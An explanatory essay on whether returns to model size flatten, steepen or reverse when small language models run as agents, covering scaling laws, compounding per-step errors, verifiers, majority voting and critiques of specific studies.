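# Do Larger Models Still Help When Small Language Models Run as Agents?

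## What it means for returns to model size to flatten or reverse

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Model size usually means the number of parameters, so an 8B model has eight billion. Models with roughly ten billion or fewer are called small language models, and many can run on a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. By 2022, the largest models had more than 500 billion parameters. Developers kept building larger models because performance had kept improving with size.

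Many language models now work as agents. An agent takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a search engine or a command line and reading the results before it picks its next step. The software around the model that makes this possible is called the agent scaffold or, often in recent work, the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness.

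Some researchers think that a small model in a scaffold with good tools and checks does nearly as well as a large one, and a few argue that the larger model can do worse. This matters for spending, since small models are far cheaper to run, and for forecasts of AI capability that rely on models getting bigger. But "size matters less for agents" can mean several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

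### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

During training, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training loss, or cross-entropy loss, measures how far off these predictions were. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text, so a lower loss is better.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, given enough data, loss falls along a power law:

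L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant that depends on how text is split into tokens. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so the loss falls by about 5% whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the amount of data and a floor. From more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters they fitted

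L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, where A sets the size of this term and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the added loss from having only D training tokens, and B and β work the same way.

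The published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from a figure and refitted the curve, and the original team confirmed that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values and data held fixed, the size penalty is 0.80 at 100 million parameters, 0.36 at 1B and 0.16 at 10B. The first tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by 0.44 and the second by 0.20. A third, to 100B, would lower it by 0.09 if the formula held at that size. That is uncertain, because *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates in compute.

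The law thus has diminishing returns even without a scaffold, and test scores show the same pattern. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, cite Meta's Llama 3.1, whose 405B version took more than four times the training compute of the 70B version. Tested without an agent, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 1.7 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Modest gains from size among agents are therefore not evidence of an effect specific to agents unless the scaffold changes how much performance improves with size.

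The formula also explains much of what people admire in small models. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175B parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3 and 2.02 for Llama 3 8B. These estimates are rough because Llama's token count lies far outside the range of the fit and the two models learned from different text. Still, more training data alone can let a newer small model match an older large one. The returns to parameter scaling are the gain from a larger model when everything else, including the training data, stays the same.

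An agent's users care about task success rather than loss, and the two can move quite differently. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues responded in 2023 that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a smoother measure shows smooth progress. But a smoother measure can make a badly wrong answer look nearly right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, which is one token away from the correct answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also cites work by Du and colleagues in which abilities appear once loss passes a certain threshold, whichever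 metric is used.

Larger models can do worse than smaller ones even without a scaffold. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a test called hindsight neglect, in which the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. In every example in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. When the question describes a good bet that lost, models with more training compute fall below chance. So a reversal among agents would not, on its own, show that the scaffold caused it.

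### One agent, one short task

Most current scaffolds derive from the loop in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a thought and then an action. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the model's input, and the loop repeats. In the paper's question-answering tasks, the agent could search for a Wikipedia page and get its first five sentences, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer.

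In one of the worked examples they wrote for the model's prompt, the question is whom Matt Groening named the Simpsons character Milhouse after. The agent's first thought is that it only needs to find Milhouse and see where the name comes from, so it searches for him. The scaffold returns the opening of the article, which covers the voice actor and the creator but not the origin of his name. The agent notes that this is missing and looks up "named after", which returns a sentence about Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. In its third step, the agent concludes that Nixon is the answer and finishes.

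In this example, the model had to choose a sensible search, notice that the first result was useless, and write each command in the exact form the scaffold accepts, but it didn't need to know about Nixon. A scaffold spares the model some work but adds other work that is not trivial. Yao and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and attributed 47% of the failures to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating steps, and another 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. A search tool should narrow the gap between large and small models if large models are ahead mainly because they remember more, but it could widen the gap if they are also better at recovering when they get stuck.

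Newer scaffolds do more than this. Guo and colleagues list six jobs: presenting observations, choosing what goes into the model's input, running the loop, executing actions, storing state, and verification. Verification includes any unit test, second model, or other verifier that checks whether a step or an answer is correct.

### Three comparisons

Write S(N, A) for the share of tasks that a model of size N completes correctly inside scaffold A, and A₀ for no scaffold, meaning a single call to the model. (This A has nothing to do with the constant in the loss formula.) For a small model N₁ and a large model N₂, the gain from size under scaffold A is S(N₂, A) − S(N₁, A). Then:

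- **Flattening** means that this gain is smaller than the gain without a scaffold, S(N₂, A₀) − S(N₁, A₀).
- **Steepening** means that it is bigger.
- **Reversal** means that it is negative: the larger model does worse than the smaller one under the same scaffold.

Published studies make at least three kinds of comparison, which readers often confuse. A *size comparison* tests small and large models in the same scaffold. A *scaffold comparison* measures how much the scaffold adds at each model size, S(N, A) − S(N, A₀). A *mixed comparison* compares a small model with a scaffold to a large model without one. The numbers below are invented success rates, in per cent, for a 4B and a 40B model.

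| Invented case | 4B alone | 4B with scaffold | 40B alone | 40B with scaffold | Gain from size, alone | Gain from size, with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 20 | 50 | 45 | 65 | 25 | 15 |
| Steepening | 20 | 50 | 45 | 85 | 25 | 35 |
| Reversal | 20 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 25 | −10 |

In every row, the small model with its scaffold beats the large model without one, 50 to 45. This mixed comparison leaves out the only column that differs between rows, so it cannot show whether returns to size flatten or steepen. It may still be useful to a buyer who has a scaffold for the small model but not for the large one.

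The other two comparisons can show both flattening and reversal. The size comparison shows a reversal directly, and it shows flattening once it is repeated without the scaffold. The scaffold comparison gives the same result. In the flattening row, the scaffold adds 30 points to the small model and 20 to the large one, and the 10-point difference is exactly how much the gain from size has shrunk. Both methods subtract the same four numbers in a different order, so either works if the study has all four.

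Real examples are less clear. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tests scaffold remedies for small agents that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. The benefit of these remedies shrinks with size in every model family tested. That is flattening, but the largest model has 1.7B parameters, and the paper does not estimate where the benefit would reach zero. The ReAct experiments point the other way. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several pages, ReAct prompting came last of four methods with Google's 8B and 62B PaLM models. At 540B it beat the version that acts without writing thoughts and trailed plain prompting by only 1.3 points. After Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct became the best method at both sizes. Whether a scaffold helps a small model may therefore depend on whether the model has been trained to use it.

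### How the verdict depends on the measure

The gains so far have been in percentage points, but whether returns to size flatten or steepen can depend on the measure. In the steepening row, the large model succeeds 2.25 times as often as the small one without the scaffold (45% against 20%) and 1.7 times as often with it (85% against 50%), so returns flatten when measured by the ratio of success rates. They steepen when measured by failures, because the large model fails 31% less often than the small one without the scaffold and 70% less often with it. In the flattening row, the large model's lead falls from 25 points to 15, but its relative reduction in failures barely changes, from 31% to 30%.

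Each of these measures can be appropriate. Someone who has to clean up after every failed task should count failures, and someone who sells completed tasks should count successes. But a claim that returns flatten is incomplete without its measure, and a result that holds in points, ratios and failures is more trustworthy than one that holds only in points.

Differences between models look larger still when measured by horizon length, the number of steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no error falls below one half. If errors at each step are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right has a horizon of about 138. A short test might miss that half-percentage-point difference even though it doubles the horizon, which is why some researchers hold that short benchmarks hide the gains from size.

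Floor and ceiling effects can also distort the trend. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran five scaffolds on four models from 0.75B to 4.7B, a rare design that varies both scaffold and size. They concluded that four sizes could not settle whether the scaffold's effect grows or shrinks as models get larger. One scaffold required a reply format that none of the small models could produce, and including it made the effect seem to rise with size. At the top end, two scaffolds had perfect scores on eight of the eighteen tasks, which left no room for a difference and made the effect seem to fall. The 3.7B model came from a different family, which produced a peak in the middle.

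### The case that small models suffice

In the Nvidia position paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that small models are powerful enough for the language work in agents, better suited to it, and necessarily cheaper for most of it. They count models with fewer than about ten billion parameters as small.

The argument starts from the premise that an agent uses only a small part of what a model can do. Prompts and context management restrict a generalist model to a narrow set of tasks, many of them repetitive, such as filling in a tool call in a fixed format. A small model fine-tuned for that format should do the task as well as the generalist, and the agent's logs supply the training data. Serving a 7B model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70B to 175B. An agent can also call a different model at each step, so developers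 don't have to choose one size for every task.

They mostly cite benchmark results as evidence. Microsoft's Phi-2, at 2.7B, matches 30B models on commonsense reasoning and code, and Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beats GPT-4o at tool calling. These results show that some small models do well at some of the tasks agents perform. They are weak evidence about the returns to size, because the models differ in training and architecture as well as in parameters. Another of their examples, the 6.7B Toolformer beating GPT-3, mixes the effect of size with the effect of the external tools Toolformer used.

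They give four replies to the obvious objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation at any language task. Scaling-law studies hold the architecture constant, but small models may do better with different architectures. Developers can fine-tune a small model for the task. Extra work at test time, such as longer reasoning, takes little compute on a small model. And agents break problems into sub-tasks so simple that a large model's ability to handle abstractions adds little.

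The first three replies are ways of making a small model good enough. A developer with the money could also fine-tune the large model or let it reason for longer, so these replies leave open whether S(N, A) still rises with N. Only the fourth implies that returns flatten, because if both models can do every piece, the larger one has no advantage. That reply also assumes that the problem has been divided well, and in one of the designs that Belcak and colleagues sketch, a large model directs the work of a small one.

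They would still call a large model, sparingly, for tasks that need general reasoning or open-ended conversation. They accept as valid the argument that large, centralised services may undercut small models through economies of scale, and say the question is still open. They also acknowledge that the industry may stay with large models because of their head start.

Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, also favor small models, saying they can match or surpass large ones at a tenth to a hundredth of the token cost. Their table of costs and success rates doesn't support this claim because, according to its caption, readers are supposed to fill in their own measurements. Their list of exceptions is more useful. They write that large models are still better at synthesis across long and complex material, knowledge-heavy questions that retrieval cannot answer,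 safety-critical judgement in unfamiliar conditions, and planning that involves a lot of search, such as complex code repair across large repositories. Repairing code in large repositories is one of the main uses of agents today.

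## What simple mathematics predicts

Belcak and colleagues expect a large model's advantage to fade once an agent breaks its work into simple steps. Arithmetic shows that the advantage should fade in some cases and grow in others, depending mostly on how many steps there are and whether anything catches the mistakes. Suppose a small model gets 90% of steps right, a large one gets 99% right, and both face a task of 20 steps.

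### Many steps and no checks

In the simplest case every step has to succeed, each step has the same chance p of success whatever happened before, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The task success rate over n steps is then

p^n

With a 90% chance of success at each step, the small model completes 0.90^20, or 12%, of its 20-step tasks. The large model, at 99%, completes 0.99^20, or 82%. A gap of 9 points on one step becomes a gap of 70 points on the whole task. The gap grows because of the task's length rather than the scaffold, but a model needs the scaffold's loop to attempt a 20-step task at all. The benefit of size will therefore tend to look larger in an agent test than in a test of single answers.

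The gap between the two models' success rates peaks at about 25 steps. By 100 steps it is down to 37 points, because the small model almost never finishes and the large one finishes only 37% of the time. At 500 steps both nearly always fail. So a benchmark can hide a big difference between two models if its tasks are very long or very short.

Horizon length avoids this problem. To find it, set p^H equal to the chosen success level s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives H ln p = ln s, or

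H = ln s / ln p

At s = 0.5, the small model's horizon is 6.6 steps and the large model's is 69. When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles it. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 therefore doubles the horizon, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.905 adds about a third of a step.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests understate the value of better models. Suppose each model in a series makes half as many errors as the one before. If their per-step success rates are 99%, 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875%, each gain is half the previous one, but their horizons roughly double each time, from 69 steps to 138, 277 and 554. Returns can therefore diminish on single steps while holding steady or even accelerating on long tasks. However, the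 formula doesn't include how much larger a model has to be to halve its errors, so it cannot show that the extra parameters are worthwhile.

### A check after every step

Now add a perfect verifier, which accepts every correct step and rejects every wrong one, and let the agent try each step up to three times. A step fails only if all three attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, that happens with probability (1 − p)^3, and the task success rate becomes

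(1 − (1 − p)^3)^n

The small model now gets 99.9% of steps right and finishes 98% of its tasks, while the large model finishes almost 100%. The gap has shrunk from 70 percentage points to 2. Retrying adds only about one extra call for every nine steps the small model takes.

On longer tasks the gap comes back:

| Steps in the task | 90% model, no checks | 99% model, no checks | 90% model, three attempts | 99% model, three attempts |
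|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 37% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 37% | 99.9% |

Allowing three checked attempts at each step cubes the error rate, so a tenfold difference in errors becomes a thousandfold one. The small model's horizon is then about 690 steps and the large model's about 690,000. Someone whose tasks take 20 steps can reasonably buy the small model, but might prefer the large one if the number of failures matters. On those tasks, the small model fails a thousand times as often as the large one with checks, compared with five times as often without them.

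Checks narrow the gap between small and large models when they catch errors early, but most of that benefit disappears if they come only at the end. Suppose the verifier checks only the finished task, as when unit tests run once the agent submits its code, and the agent may redo the whole task twice. The small model then succeeds 32% of the time and the large one 99%, so the gap is still 67 points. To reach 98%, the small model would have to be allowed about 30 attempts. It would use about eight on average, or some 160 steps instead of 22.

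### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Few verifiers are perfect. A proof checker comes close, but unit tests miss bugs, and a second model asked to judge an answer makes mistakes too. When a verifier accepts a wrong answer (a false positive), the agent stops trying and carries the error forward.

Let f be the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, and suppose it accepts all the correct ones. Each attempt is correct and accepted with probability p, wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p), and otherwise rejected and tried again. However many retries the agent has, the step it finally accepts is correct with probability

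p / (p + f(1 − p))

If f is 20%, this limit is 97.8% for the small model and 99.8% for the large one. Over 20 steps, the limits fall to 64% and 96%. Three attempts per step already come within a percentage point of these figures, so allowing more retries would barely help.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect in code. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, they generated at least 200 solutions per problem from models of very different strength. They used the benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which accepted solutions were correct. One problem requires a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

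The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that makes more mistakes will get more of them past any verifier. But Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also write more fragile code, with flaws that limited tests miss. In that case, f would depend on the model. If the verifier accepts 40% of the small model's errors and 10% of the large model's, the small model succeeds over 20 steps 42% of the time and the large model 98%, which restores most of the original gap.

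Retrying also concentrates attempts on the problems a model is worst at, because the model solves the easy ones right away and moves on. Stroebl and colleagues found that false positives grow with the number of attempts as a result. When an undetected bug did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they examined. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. False positives grew much more slowly for some model families, such as Code Llama, for reasons they could not identify. The experiments cover only short, self-contained functions with tests that people wrote. An agent that has to write its own tests would probably have a worse verifier.

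### Voting

Many steps have no test to run. A common substitute is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer. For a choice between two options and three votes, the majority is right if all three votes are right (probability p^3) or exactly two are (probability 3p^2(1 − p)). Together these make

3p^2 − 2p^3

Majority voting over three attempts raises the small model's accuracy from 90% to 97.2% per step and the large model's from 99% to 99.97%. Over 20 steps, they succeed 57% and 99% of the time, a gap of 43 points. Voting therefore reduces the large model's advantage, but much less than a perfect verifier does, because a vote needs two correct attempts out of three and the verifier needs only one.

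When accuracy is closer to one half, voting does the opposite and widens the gap between models. If two models are right 45% and 55% of the time, a majority of three votes moves them to 43% and 57%, and a majority of 101 votes moves them to about 16% and 84%. With three votes, any small gap between models in the range from 21% to 79% gets wider. On a two-way choice, voting always makes a model less accurate if it is right less than half the time. With more than two options, voting helps if the right answer is the model's most common one, even if the model gives it less than half the time.

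Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes per question grows. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, where GPT-3.5 judged 500 factual claims by a vote over 2 to 1,000 calls per claim. On one of the hard claims, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so adding votes made the wrong verdict more likely to win.

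Adding calls can raise accuracy at first and then lower it. Suppose 60% of a test's questions are easy, and a model gets 85% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right. One call gives 67.0% accuracy, while a majority vote gives 70.4% with three calls, 71.1% with five and 70.9% with seven. With more calls, accuracy falls towards 60%, because the vote gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong.

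Suppose a larger model does equally well on the easy questions but answers each hard one correctly 55% of the time. It leads the small model by 6 points on a single call, by 11 with five votes, and by 40 with unlimited votes, because it now gets every hard question right more than half the time. Voting can therefore shrink the larger model's lead on one test and widen it on another, depending on how many questions the larger model usually gets right and the small one usually gets wrong.

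The smaller model may well produce the right answer in at least one of its attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that if the most common answer is wrong but the right one is possible, then as the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of the vote tends to zero while the chance that at least one attempt is right tends to one. A good verifier could use the correct attempts that a vote discards.

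### A million steps with a cheap model

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious test of these ideas, a system called MAKER built around the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving twenty disks takes at least 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. Reasoning models that must produce the whole solution in one go usually fail beyond five or six disks.

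MAKER gives each move to a separate call. The call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. The scaffold keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has a single rival and p is above one half, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the success rate for the task. The lead k that a task requires grows only with the logarithm of its length, which is why a million steps is feasible. For a 95% chance of finishing a million steps without an error, the model with p = 0.90 would need a lead of eight votes and about ten calls per step, while the model with p = 0.99 would need a lead of four votes and about four calls. In theory, then, the large model's only advantage is that it needs about 40% as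 many calls, so the small model is cheaper overall if each of its calls costs less than 40% as much.

Using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and a lead of three votes, MAKER made every one of the million moves correctly. The scaffold also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such responses were a sign that the model had become confused. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had tested several models on a sample of single moves. Relatively small models without special reasoning training made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models. Among OpenAI's models, the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost. The open model gpt-oss-20B was cheaper still.

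This is good evidence that the mathematics of voting holds over enormous numbers of steps when its assumptions are met. It is much weaker evidence about agents in general. The prompt supplied the strategy, so no planning was needed. Every step was of the same kind, with one right answer in a fixed format, and a short computer program could have done the job. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and they say their experiment covers only carrying it out.

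Splitting the task into single moves is also essential. If each vote covered several moves, two samples would seldom agree on all of them, and the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per vote. This may help explain why Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority voting when they had models add up long lists of numbers in a single turn.

### How well the assumptions hold

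The formula p^n assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step of a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used 10,664 agent runs to test how success declines as tasks get longer. The formula fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until tasks reached a certain length and then collapsed, a pattern p^n cannot reproduce.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, from the evaluation organisation METR. METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs for it, so Ord replaced steps with minutes. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The longest task a model completes 80% of the time should also be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, as long as the longest it completes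 half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the 80% lengths are a quarter to a sixth of the 50% lengths across models. A constant failure rate is therefore a decent first approximation, but it overstates agents' reliability on short tasks. Ord later abandoned this assumption, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task.

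That conclusion may be premature as well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot show whether the failure rate rises or falls within a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half. It completes 47% of 20-step tasks. A single constant failure rate would imply 22% for 40-step tasks, but the model completes 34%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier half. The failure rate seems to fall with length even though it is constant within each task.

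Zhao also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of small calculations. It got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only in 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for most of the drop. So p depends on both the model and its scaffold, and a scaffold can raise it by showing the model only what it needs for the current step, as MAKER does. Sinha and colleagues found that error rates rose during a task, which is another reason p^n overestimates success on long tasks.

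Independence between attempts matters even more for small models, because the argument for using them depends on retries and votes. Suppose half of each model's errors are systematic, meaning that every attempt at that step fails in the same way. Then even with unlimited retries and a perfect verifier, the small model cannot exceed 95% success per step, and the large one cannot exceed 99.5%. Over 20 steps, the limits are 36% and 90%. If all errors were independent, three attempts per step would give the small model a 98% chance of completing all 20 steps.

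Systematic errors are common. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models stand in for individual voters and ran each case five times. Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of voters and Llama for 84–90%, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the groups that the models represented worst. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of votes,

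N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones. Telling each attempt to use a different strategy, the obvious remedy, did not help.

Mixing different models helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Panels of model judges have the same weakness when used as verifiers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two independent votes. MAKER avoided this problem largely because of its task. In two runs over 10,000 sampled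 moves, gpt-4.1-mini never failed twice on the same move. In the full run, however, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The last assumption is that agents never repair their own mistakes. Self-correction narrows the gap between small and large models only if small models are nearly as good at it as large ones. If an agent fixes a share r of its errors in time, its per-step success rate rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). If both models fix half of their errors, the small one completes 36% of 20-step tasks and the large one 90%, so the gap falls from 70 points to 55. If the small model fixes only 20% of its errors and the large one fixes 80%, the gap grows to 77 points.

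There is little evidence on how self-correction differs between weaker and stronger models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports a comparison in which GPT-3.5 was initially right 66% of the time and fixed 26.8% of its errors without outside help, while the strongest model was initially right 94% of the time and fixed 16.7%. The strongest model's few errors may have been the hardest to fix. If neither model changed any correct answers to wrong ones, the accuracy gap would shrink from 28 percentage points to about 20. The survey also warns that correction without outside feedback is unreliable and can lower accuracy.

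Agents often have such feedback and ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample includes only failed runs, these figures don't measure how often agents recover in successful ones. They suggest that assuming no self-correction is fairly realistic for runs that fail.

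### What it takes for the larger model to do worse

With everything else equal, task success rises with the per-step success rate p, whether the agent works unchecked, retries against a verifier or takes a vote. The larger model can therefore do worse than the smaller one under the same scaffold only if its p is lower there, it needs more steps, or it gets fewer attempts.

A lower per-step success rate is the easiest to imagine, because the relevant rate is the one the model achieves inside the scaffold. If the large model gets the command format wrong on one step in ten and the small model never does, the large model's rate drops from 99% to 89%. It then completes 10% of 20-step tasks, while the small model completes 12%. A small model fine-tuned for a particular scaffold could plausibly have this advantage over a large model that was never trained on it.

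Retries can also cause a reversal if the models fail in different ways. Suppose that the large model's errors are all systematic and the small model's are all random. With a perfect verifier and three attempts per step, the large model stays at 82% while the small one reaches 98%. This is an extreme case, but it may have some bearing on real models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to share their mistakes with other models. That result doesn't show whether they also repeat their own mistakes more.

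Extra steps alone are unlikely to reverse a large difference in ability. The 99% model would have to take 210 steps on a task the 90% model does in 20 before it became less likely to succeed. When models are closely matched, a small difference in steps can matter more than the difference in accuracy. A model that gets 98.5% of steps right and needs 20 of them is more likely to succeed than a 99% model that needs 31. A larger model that explores more or double-checks everything could therefore lose to a slightly weaker one that goes straight to the answer.

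When the scaffold has a fixed budget of money or time, the larger model gets fewer attempts because each call uses more of that budget. With a perfect verifier and independent errors, the small model with three attempts per step beats the large model with one, 98% to 82%. A second attempt per step raises the large model to 99.8%. The small model therefore comes out ahead only if the budget doesn't cover even one retry by the large model and the small model's errors are random enough for its own retries to work.

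## The same models with and without a scaffold

Arithmetically, a scaffold could shrink, widen or reverse a large model's advantage. The most direct way to find out which happens is to run models of several sizes with and without a scaffold, but few studies report all the necessary scores in a usable form.

### A U-turn among models without a scaffold

In *Rethinking Scale*, Wang and Brorsson (2026) argue that their results challenge the idea that performance always rises with parameters and computation. They tested 27 open models, ranging from 0.27B to 10.7B parameters, on 50 samples from each of 20 financial datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news, answering questions about tables of figures, and predicting bankruptcies.

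Each model ran in three setups. Alone, it simply answered the question. As a single agent, it followed the ReAct loop for up to five turns and could use a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a web search. In the multi-agent system, one instance of the model acted as a supervisor and passed the question to one of three specialists. The specialists were instances of the same model, each with its own instructions and tools. The supervisor then gave the final answer based on the specialist's reply.

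| | Model alone | Single agent | Multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gain over the model alone | 0 | 4.85 | 0.36 |
| Runs with a valid response | 99.67% | 79.92% | 72.01% |
| Tokens per sample | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |
| Seconds per sample | 12.4 | 23.3 | 22.8 |

These figures are averages over all the models, so they don't show the effect of model size. The single agent improved the answers most but returned no valid response in a fifth of its runs, often because the record of its steps exceeded the model's input limit. The multi-agent system improved the answers much less, although it used six times as many tokens as the model alone, and its supervisor sometimes failed to pass the question on.

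The claim about size comes from a chart that plots each model's effectiveness score in each setup against the energy it used per token. Without an agent scaffold, the smaller models had moderate scores, while those between 8B and 10B used more energy and scored below −0.5. Wang and Brorsson call this a "U-turn" and conclude that making models larger without a scaffold brings diminishing and eventually negative returns.

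The reported reversal is among models without a scaffold. The paper reports no such decline for the single agents, most of which scored above 0.4. Taken at face value, the chart therefore shows a steeper relationship between size and score for agents, which contradicts the view that size matters less for them.

But the score probably can't support either conclusion. Wang and Brorsson describe it as standardised with a mean and standard deviation "computed across datasets for the same model". If they calculated it that way, a score below zero means that the model did worse in that setup than its average across all three setups, and the score can't be used to compare the model with a smaller one.

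Suppose a small model scores 30% alone, 28% as a single agent and 20% in the multi-agent system, while a large one scores 60%, 70% and 65%. The large model scores twice as high alone, but standardising each model's scores separately turns its solo result into about −1.2 and the small model's into about +0.9. A U-turn could therefore appear even if solo performance rose steadily with size, as long as the scaffolds helped larger models more.

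Something like this happened at the bottom of the range, where the 270M version of Google's Gemma 3 did far better alone than as an agent on most tasks because its agents mostly failed to run. A model like that gets a high solo score by default. The chart also mixes model families and generations, from Llama 2 7B (2023) to Qwen3 8B (2025), so even a sound score would reflect more than size.

The quality measure in the table has a different weakness. For each dataset, Wang and Brorsson divide the change in score by the score of the model alone. Going from 2% to 12% counts as a gain of 5, while going from 50% to 60% counts as a gain of 0.2, though both are ten-point improvements. When the model alone scores close to zero, even a small improvement can produce a very large ratio.

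The average gain of 4.85 has no stated unit. If it is a plain ratio, as the formula implies, agents scored nearly six times as high as the models alone. A model that starts above 17% cannot improve that much even with a perfect score, so very low starting scores must account for much of the average. If it is a percentage, the agents improved quality by only about 5%.

Some of the improvement may also have come from better prompts. The models working alone got each dataset's standard prompt, unmodified. The agents' prompts told them to work out first what form the answer should take, such as yes or no, or a letter. A small model that produces the right answer but writes it in the wrong form would score higher with this instruction, even without using any tools.

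The chart's other axis shows energy per token, which understates how much energy the agents used. Energy per token fell from 1.83 millijoules for the model alone to 1.02 for the single agent and 0.52 for the multi-agent system. But the agents produced so many more tokens that energy per sample rose from roughly 4.3 joules to 8.2 and 7.6, respectively.

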